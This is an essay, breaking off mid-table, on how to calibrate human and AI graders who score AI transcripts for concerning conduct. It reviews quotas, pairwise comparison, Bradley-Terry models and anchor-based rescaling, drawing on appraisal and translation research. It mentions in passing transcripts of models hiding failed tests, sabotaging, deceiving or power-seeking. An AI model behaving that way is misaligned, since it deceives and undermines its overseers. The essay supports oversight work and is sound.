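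The experiments measured opinions, and a method people dislike can still produce accurate scores. People also don't always dislike sorting. In *Positive Reactions to a Q-Sort for Personality Assessment*, Fluckinger and Brodke had 370 students complete the same 50-item personality questionnaire as a Q-sort and on an ordinary rating scale, and the students reacted well to the Q-sort. Placing a statement about yourself in a low column harms nobody, whereas a supervisor with a quota has to give somebody a bad rating. Transcript graders are probably somewhere in between. They don't have to face a person they have rated, but they may resent having to call a harmless transcript severe.

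*Forced rating systems from employee and supervisor perspectives* (Cardinaels and Feichter, 2021) provides more direct evidence about accuracy. In a laboratory experiment, participants acting as employees worked on a creative task, and supervisors rated them either freely or with a predefined distribution. Under forced ratings, employees' actual creativity explained less of their ratings, while eloquent writing and strategic gaming, which were unrelated to creativity, explained more. An additional online experiment confirmed that forced ratings work differently when supervisors have objective measures of performance.

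One possible explanation is that supervisors who couldn't separate two people on creativity looked for some other difference. Graders of transcripts could do the same, giving the higher score to the longer transcript or the lower one to a model that apologised well. The finding is a serious warning because judgments of concern are often subjective, although a grader reading a transcript isn't being flattered by someone who wants a better score. A team can check for this by comparing how strongly free and forced scores correlate with features that shouldn't matter, such as length. If the correlation is higher for the forced scores, the quotas are probably making graders rely on those features.

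A team can also avoid asking graders for distinctions that nobody can make. For example, it could cap the top two categories and put no limit on the lowest, so that graders can give all the harmless transcripts the lowest score.

Much other research on forced distributions concerns how they change the behaviour of the people rated. *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* reports an experiment in which forced distributions raised workers' productivity by about 6 to 12 percent. In *Forced distribution rating systems and team collaboration*, Loberg, Nüesch and Foege (2021) ran three experiments with teams of three employees and a supervisor. A forced distribution of bonuses sped up a card-sorting task when people worked alone but slowed it when they worked together. It also made them share less information. By contrast, in *Rewarding the Right Way*, Sinnemann, Brkovic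 and colleagues found that groups did better on creative tasks under forced ratings. These effects aren't evidence for or against quotas on transcripts, because scoring a finished transcript doesn't change it.

### AI raters with equal quotas

Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, shows what a quota can achieve when the first three conditions hold. Lin turned 11 open AI models into 880 raters by varying the prompt wording, the answer format, how the score was calculated, and whether the model read the whole conversation or only the participant's words. Every rater scored the same 189 interviews for depression on a scale of 0 to 24. The participants had already completed a questionnaire on that scale, and 57 of them (30 percent) scored at least 10, the usual screening threshold.

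The raters differed so much in severity that some flagged nobody and others flagged everyone. When scores were sums of separate symptom ratings, the choice of model accounted for 30.0 percent of the variance, while stable differences between participants accounted for only 10.5 percent. By the earlier calculation, quotas should help a great deal in such a case.

Lin compared pairs of raters that ranked participants reasonably well, meaning that a participant above the threshold had at least a 70 percent chance of outranking one below it. With the fixed threshold of 10, two such raters on average disagreed on about 40 percent of participants. Lin then had each rater select its 57 highest-scoring participants or, in another version, its top tenth. This analysis used only raters whose scores were averages weighted by the probability of each possible answer, because those scores were fine-grained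 enough to avoid ties at the cutoff.

| | Fixed threshold | Top 30% | Top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants on whom two raters disagree | 40% | 18% | 9% |
| The same, if both raters selected at random | | 42% | 18% |
| One rater's selections missing from the other's list | | 30% | 46% |

When the two raters flagged equal numbers of people, their disagreement fell from 40 percent of participants to 18 percent. A team could easily have expected it to fall to about 2 percent based on the fixed-threshold results. In those results, 38 points of the 40 percent came from the difference in how many people each rater flagged, and only the remaining 2.3 came from the raters flagging different people.

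The remainder was small because the lenient raters flagged so many people. A rater that flags 80 percent of participants will include nearly everyone on a strict rater's list, even if the two rank people quite differently. Differences in ranking show up only when the lists are the same length. A team should therefore apply a quota to existing scores and count the remaining disagreements before introducing it, as Lin did.

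The top tenth had the lowest rate of disagreement, but only because its lists were shorter. Nearly half of the people one rater selected were missing from the other's list. When graders score transcripts, the choice of grader may therefore matter most in the small top category, which is also the most likely to lead to action.

Agreement also improved more than accuracy. When the raters selected 57 people, they disagreed with the questionnaire on 24 percent of participants, more than they disagreed with each other. About two in five of the people they selected had scored below the threshold. The quota also didn't remove the effects of arbitrary choices in the prompt. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed 20 percent of decisions with the fixed threshold and 21 percent with the quota.

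The remaining disagreement came from differences in how the raters ranked people, which no quota can remove. Every rater read all 189 interviews, and the quota matched the number of people who had screened positive, so neither unrepresentative batches nor a badly chosen quota could have caused it.

Lin also tried a method that doesn't fix in advance how many people each rater flags. Lin used 40 participants with known questionnaire scores to set each rater's threshold so that the rater flagged about the right share of them. On the other participants, disagreement fell from 40 to 20 percent and accuracy rose from 61 to 75 percent. The quota achieved about as much agreement, but with thresholds the number of people flagged could still rise or fall with the material. When Lin applied such thresholds to 86 new interviews, which used an automated interviewer and automatic transcripts, the typical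 rater flagged 37 percent of participants, while 34 percent had screened positive. Anchor items with trusted scores might be used to set graders' thresholds for AI transcripts in the same way.

More agreement didn't always mean better ratings. Another way of using the 40 known scores reduced disagreement further, to 16 percent, but the typical rater then missed more than half of the people who had screened positive.

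Lin added the equal-number comparisons after seeing the main results and describes them as exploratory. The 86 new interviews gave similar figures, though, with 20 percent disagreement and 30 percent of selections replaced. The models had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so today's leading models may agree better. A program applied the limit to scores the raters had already given, so the study can't show whether they would have ranked people more accurately by comparing the interviews directly.

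### A better model that a quota hides

Even if graders agreed perfectly on the order, a developer wouldn't know from it whether any of the transcripts is dangerous. Suppose a developer grades ten transcripts from its current model, with two in each category, and later does the same for a new model whose transcripts are all better than any of the old ones. Both models still average 3.0 and get two 5s, so a team that sends every 5 for review would send as many as before. The same problem exists in staff appraisal. Good managers may make their teams more productive, and *Supervisors and performance systems* points out that a forced curve would miss such real differences.

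Grading both models' transcripts together shows which model is better, but not by how much. In a mixed batch of 20, with four in each category, the new model's transcripts get all the 1s, all the 2s and two of the 3s. Its average is 1.8 and the old model's is 4.2. The gap would be 2.4 points whether the new model's conduct was slightly or much better, because the quotas determine its size. The old model's average has also risen from 3.0 to 4.2, although its transcripts haven't changed.

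A team could check whether the material has changed by putting two or three anchor items, which are transcripts with trusted scores, into every batch. If an anchor that deserves a 3 ends up in the top category, the rest of the batch is mild. However, in the example with one "severe" place per batch of ten, a severe anchor would fill that place, so the team would have to add another.

Free scores from before the sorting are the simplest protection. The team should lock them before the grader starts to sort, or the grader may adjust them to fit the quotas. The team can then use the two scores for different purposes:

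| Question | Score to use |
|---|---|
| Which ten transcripts should people review first? | Forced |
| Did the new model behave better than the old one in the same batches? | Both: forced for the direction, free for the size |
| How often does the model behave dangerously? | Free, with a correction for severity |
| Is this transcript dangerous? | Free, with the grader's reasons |

Conflicts between the two scores are also useful. A transcript with a free 2 and a forced 5 probably came from a mild batch. One with a free 5 and a forced 4 may be a severe transcript that the limit on 5s pushed down, so the team should review every transcript with a free 5, whatever its forced score. This rule lets back in some of the differences in severity between graders, because a severe grader will send more transcripts for review. The extra reviews are worth the time because missing a case of sabotage could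 do far more harm.

### Why forced scores aren't independent

Standard formulas for margins of error usually assume that one transcript's score doesn't affect another's. Exact quotas violate this assumption, because a transcript can move up only if another moves down. With ten transcripts and two places for each score from 1 to 5, the scores always add up to 30. If the order is random, any two scores in the batch have a correlation of −1/9.

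With these category limits, the average of the ten scores is exactly 3.0 in every batch, whatever the transcripts contain, so it measures nothing about the model. The usual formula would still give this average a margin of error of almost a point either way, which is meaningless for a number that cannot vary.

Errors spread in a similar way. If a grader misreads a harmless transcript and gives it a 5, another transcript loses that place and gets too low a score. Two graders with the same quotas can't disagree about only one transcript, because changing one score requires changing at least one other. Ten comparisons between their scores therefore provide less evidence than ten independent ones would.

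Category limits also make each model's scores depend on the other models in the batch. If a batch has five transcripts from each of two models, the models' averages must add up to 6. When one model's average falls from 3.0 to 2.4, the other's has to rise to 3.6, so a report that the first improved and the second got worse would count one result twice. Adding a third, much worse model to the batches would lower the scores of both.

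An analyst can deal with this by treating each batch, rather than each transcript, as one observation. With ten mixed batches, the analyst would calculate the difference between the two models' averages in each batch and see how much the ten differences vary. Alternatively, the analyst can shuffle the model labels within each batch several thousand times and count how often the shuffled gap is as large as the real one. Shuffling keeps every quota intact, so the test allows for the links between scores. If one grader sorted several batches, that grader's habits link those batches too, and the team needs several graders before it can generalise beyond one person's way of ordering transcripts.

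## Asking for comparisons instead of scores

Quotas produce a coarse ranking, because a grader who can give only two 5s has to choose the top two transcripts. A team can also ask graders for comparisons directly, with a question like "which of these two transcripts is more concerning?" In the earlier example, grader B gave both T7 and T9 a 3. To compare them, B only has to decide which is more concerning, so it no longer matters where B draws the line between a 3 and a 4.

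Shift and stretch don't matter either, because neither changes which of two transcripts a grader thinks is worse. Ten transcripts make 45 pairs. A's and B's free scores both order 33 of them, and they order each of those pairs the same way.

Comparisons also help when a grader's use of the scale drifts. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) points out that graders may reinterpret part of a scale after seeing more examples. But comparisons can't settle differences in values. For example, two graders who disagree about how bad whistleblowing is may still disagree about whether it is worse than hiding a failed test.

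The question should name the quality to compare. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), AI judges agreed 77.1 percent of the time on which response was better overall, and 93.7 percent of the time when comparing responses on 20 specific attributes, such as depth and organization. The 93.7 percent figure covers only cases where both judges found a clear difference, which makes agreement more likely.

### Pairs, rankings and best–worst sets

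In pairwise comparison, the grader sees two transcripts at a time. Comparing every pair once takes 45 judgments for ten transcripts, but the number grows roughly with the square of the batch size.

To rank a whole batch, the grader can compare each new transcript with the middle one in the list so far, then with the middle one in whichever half it belongs in, and so on. This takes at most 25 comparisons for ten transcripts. But a single wrong answer can put a transcript in the wrong half of the list, and no later comparison will correct it.

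In best–worst scaling, the grader sees a small set of items, usually four, and picks the two extremes. If the set is transcripts T2, T5, T7 and T9, and the grader picks T9 as most concerning and T2 as least, those two choices give the order of every pair except T5 and T7. A transcript's score is the share of its sets in which graders picked it as most concerning, minus the share in which they picked it as least concerning. A transcript that appears in eight sets, with five picks as most concerning and one as least, scores (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5. Researchers recommend using 1.5 to 2 times as many sets as there are items.

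| Method | Judgments for 10 transcripts | Judgments for 100 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 10 | 100 |
| Every pair once | 45 | 4,950 |
| Full ranking by insertion | Up to 25 | Up to 573 |
| Best–worst sets of four | 15 to 20 sets | 150 to 200 sets |

Comparing transcripts can take more effort than scoring them separately. A grader who remembered nothing between sets would need 80 readings to complete 20 sets of four, compared with 10 for separate scores. The difference matters much more for long transcripts than for single words.

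### Turning comparisons into scores

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives each transcript a score s and uses the scores to predict comparisons:

probability that a grader picks i over j = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

If T9 has a score of 2 and T7 has a score of 1, the probability that a grader picks T9 as more concerning is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. In practice, software finds the scores that make the graders' choices most probable. Graders don't need to compare every pair, as long as a chain of comparisons links all the transcripts.

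Scores of 8 and 7 would also give 0.73, because only the gap matters. CRAN's *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, a software guide, describes the scores as relative rather than absolute. The gap measures how reliably graders tell two transcripts apart, which may differ from how much worse one of them is. If every grader picks T9 over T7 every time, their choices show that the gap is large but not how large.

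### Tests with people

Kiritchenko and Mohammad's *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* mainly compares the two methods directly, though its repeated ratings also showed how inconsistent people are. Crowd workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 words and phrases were. For the rating scale, twenty workers rated each term from −4 to 4. For best–worst scaling, the researchers made 6,414 sets of four terms, and ten workers picked the most positive and most negative term in each set. Each method therefore used about 64,000 answers.

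The researchers repeatedly split the answers into random halves, used each half to score the terms, and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30 percent as many answers. The advantage was much larger on difficult items. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

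Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted one rating and one best–worst answer as equal, although a best–worst answer involves four terms and two choices. They didn't measure the effort each method took. Their test showed that the rankings were repeatable, but repeatable rankings can still be wrong.

Evidence from staff appraisal is more modest. *Preventing Rater Biases in 360-Degree Feedback by Forcing Choice* (Brown, Inceoglu and Lin, 2016) analysed 4,675 appraisals of 922 managers by themselves, their bosses, peers and subordinates. The questionnaire covered 16 competencies and came in two formats, a rating scale and a forced choice in which raters ranked descriptions of behaviour. The ratings were so biased that even unrelated competencies correlated highly. A statistical correction for this bias improved agreement between raters, but agreement was still slightly better with forced choice.

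This format compares strengths within a single manager rather than comparing managers. The equivalent for transcripts would be asking whether deception or power-seeking is more prominent in T9. The study therefore supports comparison as a way to avoid rating bias, but it doesn't test whether graders agree more on which transcript is worse.

### Tests with AI judges

Comparisons are particularly useful with AI judges, which often give two responses the same score when rating them separately. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* compared 12 judges' scores with GPT-4's preferences between pairs of responses. Strict agreement is the share of pairs in which the judge gave GPT-4's preferred response the higher score. Lenient agreement also counts ties, so the difference between the two is the share of pairs that tied. The table shows the judges with the highest and lowest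 strict agreement on the 1 to 5 scale.

| Judge and scale | Strict | Lenient | Ties | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 92.6% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 88.3% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 85.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 68.1% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale reduced ties for both judges, but only Llama gained much from it. InternLM's strict agreement rose by 17.4 points, but the share of pairs it ranked in the opposite order rose by 17.8 points, about what random tie-breaking would produce.

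Comparing responses directly can work better than scoring them. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score chatbot responses from 0 to 100 and also compare them in 7,000 pairs, with ties allowed. The scores tied in 59.8 percent of pairs and the comparisons in 3.9 percent. With a tie counted as half right, the scores agreed with the reference labels 60.5 percent of the time and the comparisons 80.6 percent. Where the scores tied but the reference labels differed, the comparisons matched the labels 78.5 percent of the time, so GPT-5 could detect many differences that its scores left out. But in a stricter test, where the judge had to choose the best of four responses and Landesberg accounted for the number of tokens used, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response.

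A way to break ties that takes less computation is to average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gives it, as Lin did for the depression ratings. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested this on three sets of political texts in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*. Comparisons beat plain scores, which bunched on a few numbers, but weighted scores generally matched or beat comparisons when the prompt included five examples. For instance, Qwen 2.5 72B's ranking of campaign advertisements by negativity correlated with human judgments at 0.92 using weighted scores and 0.87 using comparisons.

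Differences in scale use can still affect weighted scores, however. Without examples, Llama 3.3 70B ranked the advertisements better with weighted scores than with comparisons (0.89 against 0.83), but its typical error on a 0 to 1 scale was larger (0.29 against 0.19). Many commercial models also don't provide the probabilities needed for weighting.

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) found no significant overall difference between scoring and direct comparison among 12 open models used as judges. Some judges gave every reply the same score. Qwen 2.5 72B varied its scores, and on coherence, ranking the replies by those scores agreed with experts better than its direct comparisons did, with a kappa of 0.35 against 0.25.

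This test probably favours scoring, because the experts never compared replies. Alali and colleagues derived the correct answers from the experts' separate scores, and half of the coherence pairs were ties. A judge that picked a winner in those pairs was marked wrong, even if an expert asked to compare the two replies would have picked the same one. TASTE's pairs also came from separate scores, but it included only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, so it had no ties.

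### Costs and remedies

Like quotas, comparisons within a batch only rank transcripts relative to each other, so they don't show whether any of the transcripts is dangerous or whether a new model has improved.

Reference transcripts of known level can turn comparisons into scores. Suppose trusted reviewers agree that two transcripts only just deserve a 4. The team includes them in the comparisons and gives at least a 4 to any transcript with a higher Bradley–Terry score than both. The reviewers' threshold for a 4 then applies to every transcript, whichever graders compared it.

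Using a single reference is risky, though. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that the ranking of AI models changed with the baseline model that the judge compared them to. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the rank correlation with human preferences from 0.950 to 0.964. A team should therefore use several references and also compare ordinary transcripts with each other.

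**Order of presentation.** A judge may favour a transcript because it comes first or second. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices were split almost evenly between the two positions, while Qwen 3 8B's were 19 points away from an even split. Even stronger models can be inconsistent on long texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6 percent of pairs in one dataset when the order was reversed.

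The direction of the bias can change with the kind of text being compared. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 tasks in Yagubyan (2026), *The Coin Flip Judge?*, but mostly favoured the second when it compared news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026). A correction estimated on one kind of text may therefore increase the bias on another.

The usual remedy for order effects is to run each comparison in both orders and count contradictory answers as a tie, which doubles the number of comparisons. Contradictions harm the final ranking less than you might expect from how often they occur, because they are most common when two items are close. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six judges compare school texts for readability. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same answer in both orders for 66 percent of the quarter of pairs closest in readability and 96 percent of the quarter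 furthest apart. Gemma 3 4B did so for only 22 percent of all pairs, yet its final ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with teachers' judgments, about the same as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69.

Scoring each response separately has order effects too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that reordering the criteria in a rubric can change which response a judge scores highest.

As with quotas, a grader who has to choose between two equally concerning transcripts may base the choice on something irrelevant. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the response a judge had liked less to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, without changing its content. This reversed about 35 percent of direct comparisons but only 9 percent of preferences based on separate scores. Separate scores could still detect a difference in quality. When they made responses that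 broke formatting instructions sound more assertive, separate scores still identified the better response, while comparisons often failed to.

Allowing ties helps only if graders use them. The judges in that study could declare a tie, but did so in only 2 to 7 percent of comparisons between responses that followed the instructions equally well. When they scored the responses separately, the scores tied in 85 to 93 percent of cases.

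A tie option also brings back a private threshold, since each grader decides how small a difference counts as a tie. In *MindTailor* (2026), pairs of AI judges agreed on 66 to 76 percent of comparisons with ties included, and on 82 to 91 percent of those where neither judge declared a tie. Agreement was higher in the second group partly because those comparisons were easier. Davidson's 1970 extension of Bradley–Terry, which the ranking software Scorio includes, adds a number for how readily graders declare ties. Two equal transcripts tie a third of the time if that number is 1, and half the time if it is 2. An analyst could estimate this number separately for each grader.

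**Cycles.** A grader may pick T5 over T6, T6 over T8, and T8 over T5. No ranking can match all three choices. Xu and colleagues found inconsistencies of this general kind in 4 to 8 percent of cases with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and in more than 20 percent with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. Brocai and Becker found no complete cycles in their data, only inconsistencies that involved ties. Bradley–Terry compromises between conflicting choices, so if these three were the only data, it would give all three transcripts the same score. Cycles therefore remove some detail from a ranking but seldom ruin it, as long as each transcript is in many comparisons.

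### Comparisons or category limits

Comparisons are preferable when batches are small or differ from one another. They don't require graders to give a particular score in every batch, so a transcript's result depends less on which others happen to be in its batch. The team can also pair transcripts from different batches to put them all on one scale.

Pairwise comparisons also suit long transcripts and AI judges, because two transcripts may fit in a grader's memory or a model's prompt when ten don't. They can also show that T10 is worse than T9 when a quota would give both a 5.

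Category limits usually take less work than pairwise comparisons when people can read a whole batch at once and only need to choose a fixed number for review. Sorting ten short transcripts into five categories takes one careful reading and some rearranging, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 90 judgments.

Comparing only the transcripts that tie in a grader's free scores saves most of that work. Grader B's scores leave ten pairs tied, so ten comparisons would cover them, or twenty if the grader sees each pair in both orders.

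## Rescaling scores and calibrating on shared items

Comparisons require new judgments, but a team that already has thousands of scores can correct those scores with arithmetic. The correction can use each grader's own scores or anchor items that every grader has scored.

| Correction | New score | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | score − grader's mean + overall mean | Batches that are equally concerning on average |
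| Z-scores | (score − grader's mean) / grader's standard deviation | Batches with the same average and the same spread |
| Anchor shift | score + (trusted mean − grader's mean), with both means taken over the anchors | Perhaps 10 to 30 anchors |
| Anchor line | intercept + slope × score | More anchors, from every part of the scale |
| Rising curve | the trusted level that goes with each score | Several anchors for each score the grader uses |

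### Centring and z-scores

With grader A as the reference, centring adds 1 to each of grader B's scores for the ten transcripts. As before, this raises exact agreement from 2 to 6 of 10, but also creates two new disagreements. Both graders originally gave T1 and T2 a 1, but the shift raises all of B's 1s to 2.

Z-scores also correct for spread. B's scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, so a 3 from B has a z-score of 1. To put B's z-scores on A's scale, the analyst multiplies them by A's standard deviation (1.41) and adds A's mean (3).

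| B's score | Centred | Z-score on A's scale | Rounded, with 5 as the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.59 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.41 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.83 | 5 |

After rounding, the two methods give the same scores, so agreement is again 6 of 10. Without rounding, the z-scored values are slightly closer to A's scores than the centred values are.

No fixed conversion could produce more than six matches, because it must give the same new score to all outputs that B scored the same. B's 1s can produce at most two matches, B's 2s another two, and B's 3s and single 4 one each.

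Centring can also add error, because a grader's average depends partly on which transcripts the grader happened to get. In random batches of n transcripts, the true batch average has a variance of σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the transcripts' levels of concern. Centring therefore helps only if the variance of the graders' severity is larger than σ²/n. This means the standard deviation of severity must be more than about a third of σ with batches of ten, and more than a tenth of σ with batches of 100. In Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays, the standard deviation of severity was about half that of essay quality, so centring would have helped with random batches of only four essays.

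### When one grader gets worse transcripts

That calculation assumes random batches. Suppose instead that A scores only T1 to T5, and another grader with the same scoring habits scores T6 to T10.

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 | T7 | T8 | T9 | T10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Centred score | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

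The graders use the scale identically, so their scores need no correction. Centring still raises the first five scores by 1.2 and lowers the last five by 1.2, and T5 now looks worse than T10. If the first five transcripts came from one model and the last five from another, both centring and z-scores erase the real gap of 2.4 points between the models.

In *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, Knowles (2021) found signs of this problem at WMT, an annual conference that ranks machine-translation systems. Annotators rate translated sentences from 0 to 100, and the organisers convert the ratings to z-scores and average them for each system. If z-scores removed only the differences between annotators, deleting one system's ratings would never change the order of the others. Knowles deleted the ratings of human translations, which the organisers had mixed in with the machine translations,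 and recalculated the rankings for 2018 to 2020.

| How the organisers filled each batch | Language pairs in which the order changed | Language pairs in which the statistically distinct groups changed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sentences, from nearly every system | 4 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Whole documents, from only some systems | 18 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

Deleting the best or the worst system had a similar effect. Many of the changes were small, such as two close systems swapping ranks, but some would have altered a conclusion. In the 2020 English–German data, halving the human translations' ratings moved one system from slightly below another to significantly above it, although neither system's ratings had changed.

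Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested when z-scores help. Professional translators marked the errors in translations by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three translators rating each document. The researchers used nearly 140,000 ratings to simulate many smaller studies and calculated how often repeating a study would preserve the direction of every significant difference between systems.

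Z-scores improved this stability only modestly when one rater handled every system's translation of a document. They helped much more when raters received translations without this grouping, or when a few raters did most of the rating. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly, because the largest gains come in studies that don't follow their other advice. Grouping the translations helped more than z-scores did, and roughly doubled stability for English–German.

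The two studies are compatible. Riley's simulated raters received random assignments, so over many documents a rater's average mostly reflected severity. The conference's batches held about 100 sentences from a few documents, and in some of its data each batch counted as a separate annotator, so an average depended much more on the batch's contents. Riley and colleagues also measured whether rankings repeat, and rankings can repeat without being right.

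A team that tests several models can copy the grouping by giving one grader every model's transcript from the same test scenario. All the models are then graded with the same severity, so comparing them requires little correction.

### Taking the correction from anchor items

Anchors help distinguish a severe grader from a bad batch, because every grader's correction is calculated from the same transcripts. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (Licht, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used anchors to compare translation quality across 14 languages, each of which needed different graders. Evaluators scored from 1 to 5 how well each translation kept the meaning. They also scored the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences, which the researchers had picked from earlier rounds because several people had agreed on their scores.

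To correct an evaluator's scores, the analyst shifts them all by the same amount. If the agreed scores for the anchors average 3.0 and the evaluator's scores for them average 3.2, the analyst subtracts 0.2 from every score that evaluator gave. The researchers calculated one shift per language, which raised the correlation between human scores and an automatic measure of quality from 0.797 to 0.854. They also fitted a line, using the average score of professional human translations as a second fixed point, but this did slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.839. Fitting the line also requires assuming that the human translations are equally good in every language. Because the automatic measure is crude, these correlations are not direct evidence that the corrected scores are more accurate.

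Fitting a line also takes more data than estimating a shift. Suppose T2, T5 and T9 are the anchors and A's scores for them (1, 3 and 5) are the trusted ones. B gave them 1, 2 and 3, so the average shift is 1, the same as for all ten transcripts. But the best-fitting line for these anchors has a slope of 2, compared with 1.3 for all ten, and it would turn B's 4 into a 7.

Fitting by ordinary regression minimises the squared error, but its predictions vary less than the trusted scores do, so too few transcripts will reach a high cutoff. Setting the slope to the ratio of the two standard deviations on the anchors preserves the spread, but makes the average error slightly larger.

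Fitting a rising curve doesn't require assuming that the steps between scores are even. The usual method, isotonic regression, replaces each score a grader uses with the average trusted score of the anchors they gave it to. If a higher score would get a lower value than the score below it, both get the average across their combined anchors. With all ten transcripts as anchors, B's scores get the same values as when the team matched them to A's distribution, but the value for a 4 depends on a single transcript.

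*Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) shows that scores on shared items can't correct some differences in how annotators use a scale. For each of six language pairs at the 2022 translation conference, the annotators all scored one set of about 100 sentences on a slider from 0 to 100. One English–Japanese annotator never scored below 52, which shifting and stretching the scores could mostly fix. Another gave every sentence a score between 83 and 87, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. Z-scores would turn a one-point difference between that annotator's scores, which may be only six pixels on the slider, into 1.3 standard deviations. Others put nearly all their scores at the slider's tick marks.

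The median rank correlation between pairs of English–Japanese annotators was only 0.25, and for one pair it was −0.10. Rescaling can't raise those figures. Shared items are still useful here because they show that the graders disagree about more than the scale.

Annotators generally used the slider the same way on the shared set as on the rest of their work. The exception was a group of deliberately damaged translations, which most annotators scored extremely low. The shared set didn't include any of these. Anchors for transcripts should therefore include severe misconduct, even if it is rare in the real batches.

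The shared set takes up a smaller fraction of each person's work when they grade more items. It made up about 11 percent of a typical English–Japanese annotator's work, but only about 3 percent for English–Chinese, where a few people did most of the scoring.

### Do graders see the anchors alike?

If graders disagree about an anchor for reasons other than scale use, the correction spreads that disagreement to all their other scores. Survey researchers have the same problem when they ask people to rate their own happiness. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) gave 3,358 online workers calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone. Using a slider from 0 to 100, the workers rated how dark circles were and how well people were doing based on descriptions of their lives. They used the same slider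 to answer questions about their own lives.

The shift-and-stretch model fitted the answers to the calibration questions well. About three-fifths of the variation in scale use appeared across different subjects, and the rest was specific to particular subjects. When some people answered again, typically seven weeks later, about half of the variance in their shifts and nearly 90 percent of the variance in their stretches had persisted. If graders of transcripts are similar, a team needs to re-measure their shifts more often than their stretches.

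The researchers checked the correction against facts that people could report in physical units, such as height. People's ratings of their own height from 0 to 100 matched their height in physical units more closely after the correction. The correction hardly changed the relationship between life satisfaction and demographic traits, but it changed several results for anxiety, because people's scale use differed more around typical anxiety scores. A grader's shift can likewise be small near 2 and large near 4, so a team that flags transcripts at 4 should choose many anchors near that level.

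With so few calibration questions, estimates for individual people were biased and noisy. Benjamin and colleagues therefore corrected averages and other group statistics instead of individual answers. A team with few anchors should also be reluctant to change the score of a single transcript.

Kaiser (2026) lists four assumptions behind the method in *Comments on*, a set of slides about this research. Each assumption could fail in transcript grading.

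| Assumption | A grader who would violate it |
|---|---|
| A straight line converts one person's scale use into another's | One whose categories have very uneven widths |
| Everyone perceives the calibration questions in the same way | One who approves of the whistleblowing in an anchor |
| People use the scale in the same way for calibration questions as for other questions | A judge that is more lenient towards one developer's models |
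| Errors are independent | A judge that misreads every long transcript |

Shared perception is probably the hardest to achieve. Suppose the trusted score for a whistleblowing anchor is 4, but a grader gives it a 1 because people were in danger. The correction would treat this as leniency and raise all of that grader's scores, including those for hidden test failures. The researchers used circles to avoid such disagreements, but a neutral question measures only general scale use, not habits specific to the subject.

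Kaiser suggests recalculating the results with different sets of calibration questions. For transcripts, an analyst can do this by leaving out one anchor at a time. If removing an anchor changes a grader's shift a lot, the graders may disagree about that transcript, and someone should ask them why.

### What anchoring did for AI essay graders

Sunkavalli's essay study is the most thorough test of anchoring with AI judges. In it, 12 judges from four providers scored 2,377 essays in two languages, and the judges' severity spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Each judge scored every essay in its part of the study at least three times, and all the scoring cost about $460. On the Brazilian essays, a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates how harshly each grader scores, ranked the judges in the same order as their raw averages did.

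A judge's severity also depended on the rubric. When Sunkavalli paraphrased it, the judges' order from lenient to severe stayed much the same in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted some judges by up to 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores. Turning off random sampling, by contrast, moved no judge by more than 9 points. Anchors scored under an old rubric therefore can't correct a judge's scores under a new one.

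To test the corrections, Sunkavalli repeatedly drew up to 100 Brazilian essays as anchors, estimated each judge's correction from the anchors' human scores, and applied it to 400 other essays. The table shows the results with 100 anchors. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference from the human scores, averaged over all the judges. The last two columns are for Amazon's Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap judges, and use a pass mark of 600.

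| Correction | Typical error | Essays wrongly failed | Essays wrongly passed |
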